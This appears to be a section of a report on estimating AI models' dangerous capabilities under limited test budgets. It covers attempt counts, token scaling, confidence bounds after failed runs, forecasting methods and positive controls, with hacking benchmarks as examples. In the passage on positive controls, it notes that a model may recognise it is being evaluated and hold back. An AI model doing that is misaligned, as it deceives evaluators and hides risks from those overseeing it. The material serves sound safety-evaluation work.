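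The programs are public, so the models may have seen the originals during training. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that models rebuilt several programs with no sign of it and failed on some they seemed to have memorized. Epoch AI therefore thinks memorization doesn't explain most of the results, but can't rule out that it helped.

### Where the curves flatten

The clearest plateau is the HealthBench one described earlier. AISI thinks more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question can't run a test like these.

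The HealthBench result is also weaker evidence than a cap of 10 million tokens suggests. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a model submitted three answers in a row that meant essentially the same thing. Without feedback, this rule ended every attempt on HealthBench. The models had stopped producing new answers long before the cap, so the study doesn't show what 10 million tokens of actual work would achieve. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34.5% of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

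joelbkr accepts that a single attempt typically levels off over time, but separate attempts can get around this, as they did on HealthBench, if something can pick out the successful one. METR quotes *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Bradley Brown and colleagues found that common ways of choosing an answer without an automatic check stop improving after several hundred samples.

The broadest evidence for plateaus comes from an analysis of published benchmark results that Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote as a fellow with MIRI's governance team. Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and compared the average score of the ten best at different levels of token use. In every period, the curve flattened as token use rose, and in most periods the model that used the most tokens didn't have the highest score.

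This is good evidence that nobody can buy unlimited ability from an existing model, but much weaker evidence that scores in a particular tester's evaluation have levelled off. Portilla mostly compares different models that used different amounts of inference, whereas a tester wants to know what one model would do with more. The benchmarks in the comparison over time are largely exam-style questions, and scores on them can't go above 100%.

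A curve with diminishing returns per token hasn't necessarily flattened. On the second section's example curve, going from 2 million to 4 million tokens adds 5.4 points, and so does going from 20 million to 40 million, although each additional token in the second step adds only a tenth as much.

The budgets in Portilla's analysis can also be small by an attacker's standards. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about a tenth of the computation used for larger models needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger models reached with 111,300. At $1.20 per million tokens, even 1.6 million cost less than $2.

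### Would an attacker know what had worked?

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the model found out when it had succeeded. If attackers don't get that information, the measured curves may overstate what they can achieve.

McFadyen and colleagues ran their five main benchmarks with and without feedback on which answers were wrong, so they can estimate the effect of that feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically clear difference to the success rate on the other three benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a larger budget added almost the same amount with feedback (11.9 points) as without it (11.4), so feedback can't explain that gain.

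Even the scores measured without feedback count the best answer, which an attacker would have to pick out from the wrong ones. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro didn't show the drop described earlier when only the first or last answer counted, because models kept a correct answer once they had found it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

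Someone developing an exploit on a private copy of the software usually has the feedback, because the exploit either runs or fails. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic when it comes from code execution, formal proofs or tool outputs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. The higher curves are therefore the right ones to use for software flaws.

A person following a model's advice in a biology laboratory may wait weeks for a result, and a failed experiment may not show which step was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain from trying again. If each check were an experiment costing $500, 13 of them would cost $6,500, and the modest attacker could afford two. The gain from a larger budget without feedback is a better guide for this person. On that benchmark it was 8.3 points, compared with 15.5 with feedback.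 Even 8.3 is probably too high, because the researchers, who knew the correct answers, did the choosing.

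## Estimating performance at a budget the evaluator cannot afford

Attackers who can check their results on a private copy of a program may make a thousand attempts, as Anthropic's team did in its search of OpenBSD. Testers have to cover many tasks and several models, so they usually make far fewer. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, made five attempts per task under each set of conditions. Such testers have to estimate how a model would perform with more or longer attempts.

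### Why matching the attacker is not enough

The formula in the first section gives the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt. Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times on one task and it fails every time. A success rate of 3% would produce that result about 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3%. The true rate might be 0.3%. The model would then have about a 74% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

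| Failed runs, with no success | Highest p at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance in 1,000 attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 28,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

If a tester makes 1,000 attempts and all of them fail, the tester still can't rule out a 95% chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The same holds whenever the tester and attacker make equal numbers of attempts, because the tester's upper bound on the success rate per attempt is the rate at which that many attempts would all fail 5% of the time. To show by sampling alone that the attacker's chance is under 10%, the tester needs about 28 failed runs for every attempt the attacker can make. At $10 per run, the average in AISI's hacking tests, the attacker would spend $10,000 on 1,000 attempts and the tester would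 spend about $280,000.

### When attempts are not independent

Separate runs of one model on one task are close to independent because each starts from scratch, but they share the same prompt and tools. If the prompt leaves out something the model needs, every run may fail for that reason, and an attacker with a better prompt won't have that problem.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses a standard correction for correlated runs. If runs come in groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group, n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With four prompts, 25 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, 100 runs carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. The upper bound on p then rises from 3% to roughly 10%. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but correlated runs always make a spotless result easier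 to get by luck.

Repeated errors also limit the attacker, because a thousand attempts are little better than one if the model makes the same wrong guess every time.

Differences between tasks have a similar effect on an average score. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts across a large set of tasks, and an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at each task:

| How success rates vary between tasks | Tasks solved after 1,000 attempts each |
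|---|---|
| Every task at 1% | 99.996% |
| Moderate variation | 91% |
| Most tasks far below 1%, a few well above it | 37% |
| One task in 100 always solved, the others never | 1% |

In the middle rows, success rates are assumed to follow beta distributions (a flexible family of curves for probabilities) with parameters (1, 99) and (0.1, 9.9). All four sets of tasks have the same average score on a single attempt, so a tester who knows only that average can't tell which row applies.

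### Forecasting many attempts from a few

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that the average success rate over many tasks rises predictably with the number of attempts, k. The negative logarithm of the success rate roughly follows a power law, a × k^(−b), where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. This is surprising because, under the formula for a single task, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

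In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that for each of 128 mathematics problems, the chance of it remaining unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across problems falls more slowly because a few problems have tiny success rates and stay unsolved after many attempts. For example, if success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 9% of problems would remain unsolved after ten attempts, compared with 0.1% if every problem had a 50% success rate.

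The forecast therefore depends mostly on the hardest tasks, and a small test gives the least information about those. A task with a success rate of one in a thousand will usually show no successes in 100 attempts, the same result as an impossible task. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate how success rates are distributed across all tasks, including rates too low for the test to measure, and calculate the average from that distribution. On artificial data with a known answer, their method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms.

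Some of the same researchers later found faults in both methods. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the straight-line method often predicts success rates above 100%. The method treats scores at different numbers of attempts as independent observations, although they come from the same runs, and assumes that a power law already holds at small numbers of attempts, where it may not. The 2025 distribution method did better but consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

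Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task. They also give the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, since learning whether an easy task has a 25% or 75% success rate barely improves the forecast. Using an average of 1 to 100 attempts per task, they forecast results for up to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts came closest to the true values, which they knew from 10,000 recorded attempts per task.

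Their method assumes that every task has a fixed success rate above zero, so it predicts that enough attempts will eventually solve everything, a bias that safety testers can tolerate. More seriously, it doesn't cover attackers who learn from one attempt and change the next. The data also can't be used to measure success rates below one in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues warn that AI developers may need to forecast several orders of magnitude further than they did.

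In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how probable the unwanted response was for each query, even when the model didn't give it, and study how the largest probability grows as they add queries. This let them forecast risk for up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they tested. In one comparison, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

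A factor of ten is still a wide margin when the tester needs to know whether an attacker's chance of success is 2% or 20%. The method also needs a probability for each response, which is fairly easy to calculate for a short answer. But an agent's attempt can run to thousands of steps, and the tester usually learns only whether it worked.

### Extending the curve to longer attempts

A tester can estimate how a longer attempt would score by extending a line through the scores from shorter ones. The 52% given earlier for an attacker with 833 million tokens per attempt was extrapolated this way from the example curve's scores at 2 million and 50 million tokens.

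That forecast is much less certain than the two scores behind it. If each score came from a separate set of 100 attempts, sampling error alone would give the forecast a 95% interval of about 35% to 69%. With a threshold of 40%, the tester couldn't tell whether the model would score above or below it.

The line may also flatten. AISI explains the smooth rise by suggesting that each larger budget lets the model solve another group of tasks that need more compute. If so, the score can keep rising only while the test contains tasks that the next increase in budget would make solvable. A model that has solved the longest tasks in the test will seem to have levelled off, even if it could do much longer ones.

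Performance can also level off because of the model's own limits. On Humanity's Last Exam, none of the six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested had levelled off by 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of them had by 5 million. Extending the early part of those curves in a straight line would have overestimated the later scores. On the simulated attack *The Last Ones*, completion rates below 30 million tokens were all zero, so a line through them would have underestimated the rates at larger budgets.

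Extending the line by one or two doublings seems reasonable if the score is still rising steadily and is far from the threshold. Going from 50 million to 833 million tokens takes about four doublings.

### Scoring partial progress

A score for partial progress can show improvement before the first complete success. AISI, for example, counts how many of the 32 steps in *The Last Ones* a model completes. A tester who sees that count rising knows not to treat a completion rate of zero as a plateau.

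In 2024, Phuong and colleagues used partial progress to estimate the chance of complete success. They divided a task into milestones, started the model at each one as if it had finished the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates. If a task has four milestones with a 10% success rate each, the model completes it about once in 10,000 attempts. A tester would need thousands of full runs to see one success, but could estimate each milestone's success rate from a hundred short runs.

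*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone-based estimates with real success rates on ten tasks, using 100 full runs and 100 runs per milestone. When only runs that passed every milestone in order counted as successes, the estimate was consistent with the real rate on nine of the ten tasks. When any run with the right final answer counted, the real rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were generally too low. Models had found routes that the milestones left out, and an attacker would also accept any route that works.

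A related method, in which an expert picks the most useful of several suggestions at each step, did even worse. Each step multiplies the estimate by at most one half, even when the model's first suggestion is good, so after ten perfect steps the estimate is below one in a thousand.

Partial results can also be used to bound an attacker's chance of success, but the bound depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a four-milestone task on which a model had failed all ten attempts at each milestone. From those 40 failures, it calculates, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts at single milestones an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but only 10 if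 the attacker keeps all earlier progress.

An attacker who works on a private copy or has a lasting foothold in a network can save progress. To show that such an attacker's chance of success is below 0.01% over a million attempts, a tester would need about 16 million failed runs. If every failure erased the attacker's progress, the tester would need only about 1,200.

These figures assume that the attacker has no other route and is no more likely to pass a milestone than the model was in the test. The bound also fails if the success of different attempts depends on a shared hidden cause. For example, if one fact about the target decides whether every step works, a model that passes the first milestone will probably pass the rest.

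### Human time and the tokens a task needs

The time a task takes a skilled person gives a rough idea of how many tokens an attempt needs. AISI compared the two on 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, using the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens on each task. The tokens needed rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

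If the fewest tokens that produced a success on a one-hour task was 2 million, a 20-hour task would need between 16 and 40 million. *The Last Ones*, a 20-hour task, took 30 million, which is within that range. A tester with a cap of 10 million could have worked out in advance that a failure would be weak evidence.

The relation is less reliable when extrapolated further. It doesn't quite match AISI's rounded figures from the previous section, which were thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes 60 times as long should need 60 times the tokens, so 5,000 tokens for a minute would become only 300,000 for an hour. The figures fit that exponent only if "thousands" means tens or hundreds of thousands.

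AISI also reports considerable variation around the trend and has tested it only in software and cybersecurity. The comparison includes only tasks that some model solved, so it omits tasks that no model could do within the cap. The trend can show that a cap is too low, but a cap above the predicted minimum may still be far too low for a particular model.

AISI's planned "minimum informative budgets", introduced earlier, would add a check on the model's reach. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, a task counted as within reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. This rule excludes lucky successes, but it also misses tasks that the model solves only rarely. With five attempts, a task that the model solves 10% of the time would count as within reach only 8% of the time, although an attacker with 50 attempts would almost certainly solve it. So a budget that is large enough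 to measure reach can still be too small to support a claim about persistent attackers.

An evaluator could try to forecast performance at a high budget from runs at several small ones. AISI says it is developing methods for this but still lists as an open question whether such forecasts are possible.

### What else the money buys

All these estimates keep the model and its tools fixed. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the Princeton-led study behind the $36 figure given earlier, compares five ways for an attacker to spend that money. The agent initially solved 58% of 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. The best results improved on that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. The gains were largest where the attacker could retry from the same starting point, and part of them came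 from having several chances.

The gain may not be the same size on harder tasks or newer models. Some of the money was also spent on things other than inference during the attack, which a cap on inference leaves out. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least increase the number of attempts and the length of each until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has.

### What a failed test is worth

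A failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the same test would probably have detected the ability in a model that had it. Kaur recommends measuring this with a positive control, a reference model that is known to have the ability. Let q1 be the test's success rate with a capable model and q0 its success rate with a model whose risk is acceptable. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

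((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n

If q1 and q0 are equal, the fraction is 1, and failures don't change the odds, however many there are. For a task that only a capable model can complete, q0 is zero and the fraction depends only on q1. Kaur derives the evidence needed from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the failures have to reduce the odds by a factor of 100.

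| Control's success rate at the cap | Failures needed for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 30% | 13 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

Claude Mythos Preview could serve as the control for *The Last Ones*, since it finished three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. If another model then failed ten attempts under the same conditions, the odds that it was equally capable would fall about 35-fold. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the control's own success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. At 7%, the ten failures would only halve the odds. With a cap of 10 million tokens, Mythos Preview would have failed too, so another model's failures would not be evidence that it was less capable.

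According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the success rate. Without it, readers can't tell how much evidence a failed test provides. A control can also make the test look more sensitive than it is, for example if the model under test notices that it is being evaluated and holds back. Testers also have to count a series of dependent steps as one trial, whether an expert sends a model 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, or an agent takes 1,000 steps.

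### A safety margin or a weaker claim

A tester who can't match the attacker's budget can require a lower score at the largest budget they can test. On the example curve, going from 50 million to 833 million tokens adds about 22 percentage points. To stay below 40% at the larger budget, a model would have to score below about 18% at the smaller one, or lower still to allow for sampling error. The example model scores 30% at the smaller budget, so the tester would have to treat it as above the threshold.

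METR (2024) suggests another way to estimate what further work would achieve. The tester makes a basic effort to elicit the ability, then treats the remaining failures differently depending on how easily more effort would fix them. If a model solved 20 of 100 tasks and 30 of its failures came from badly formatted commands, the tester could act as if it might solve 50. This method accounts for weak tools as well as a limited budget, but it depends on the tester's judgement about what is easy to fix.

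Any margin needs some evidence for its size, and Anthropic found in 2024 that it couldn't confidently establish the sixfold margin in its own policy. A margin is easiest to defend when a control has succeeded at the tested cap and the model would remain below the threshold even at the top of the forecast's range. Even then, the margin may lead to safeguards the model didn't need.

If the evidence can't support a margin, the tester should narrow the claim to what the test covered. For the example model, the claim would be "below 40% for anyone who spends up to $60 on a single attempt with these tools". A claim about repeated attempts has to be narrower still. If a model fails 100 independent runs at a task, the tester can say with 95% confidence that an attacker who makes three attempts of the same length has less than a 10% chance of success. A fourth attempt raises the bound to 11%.
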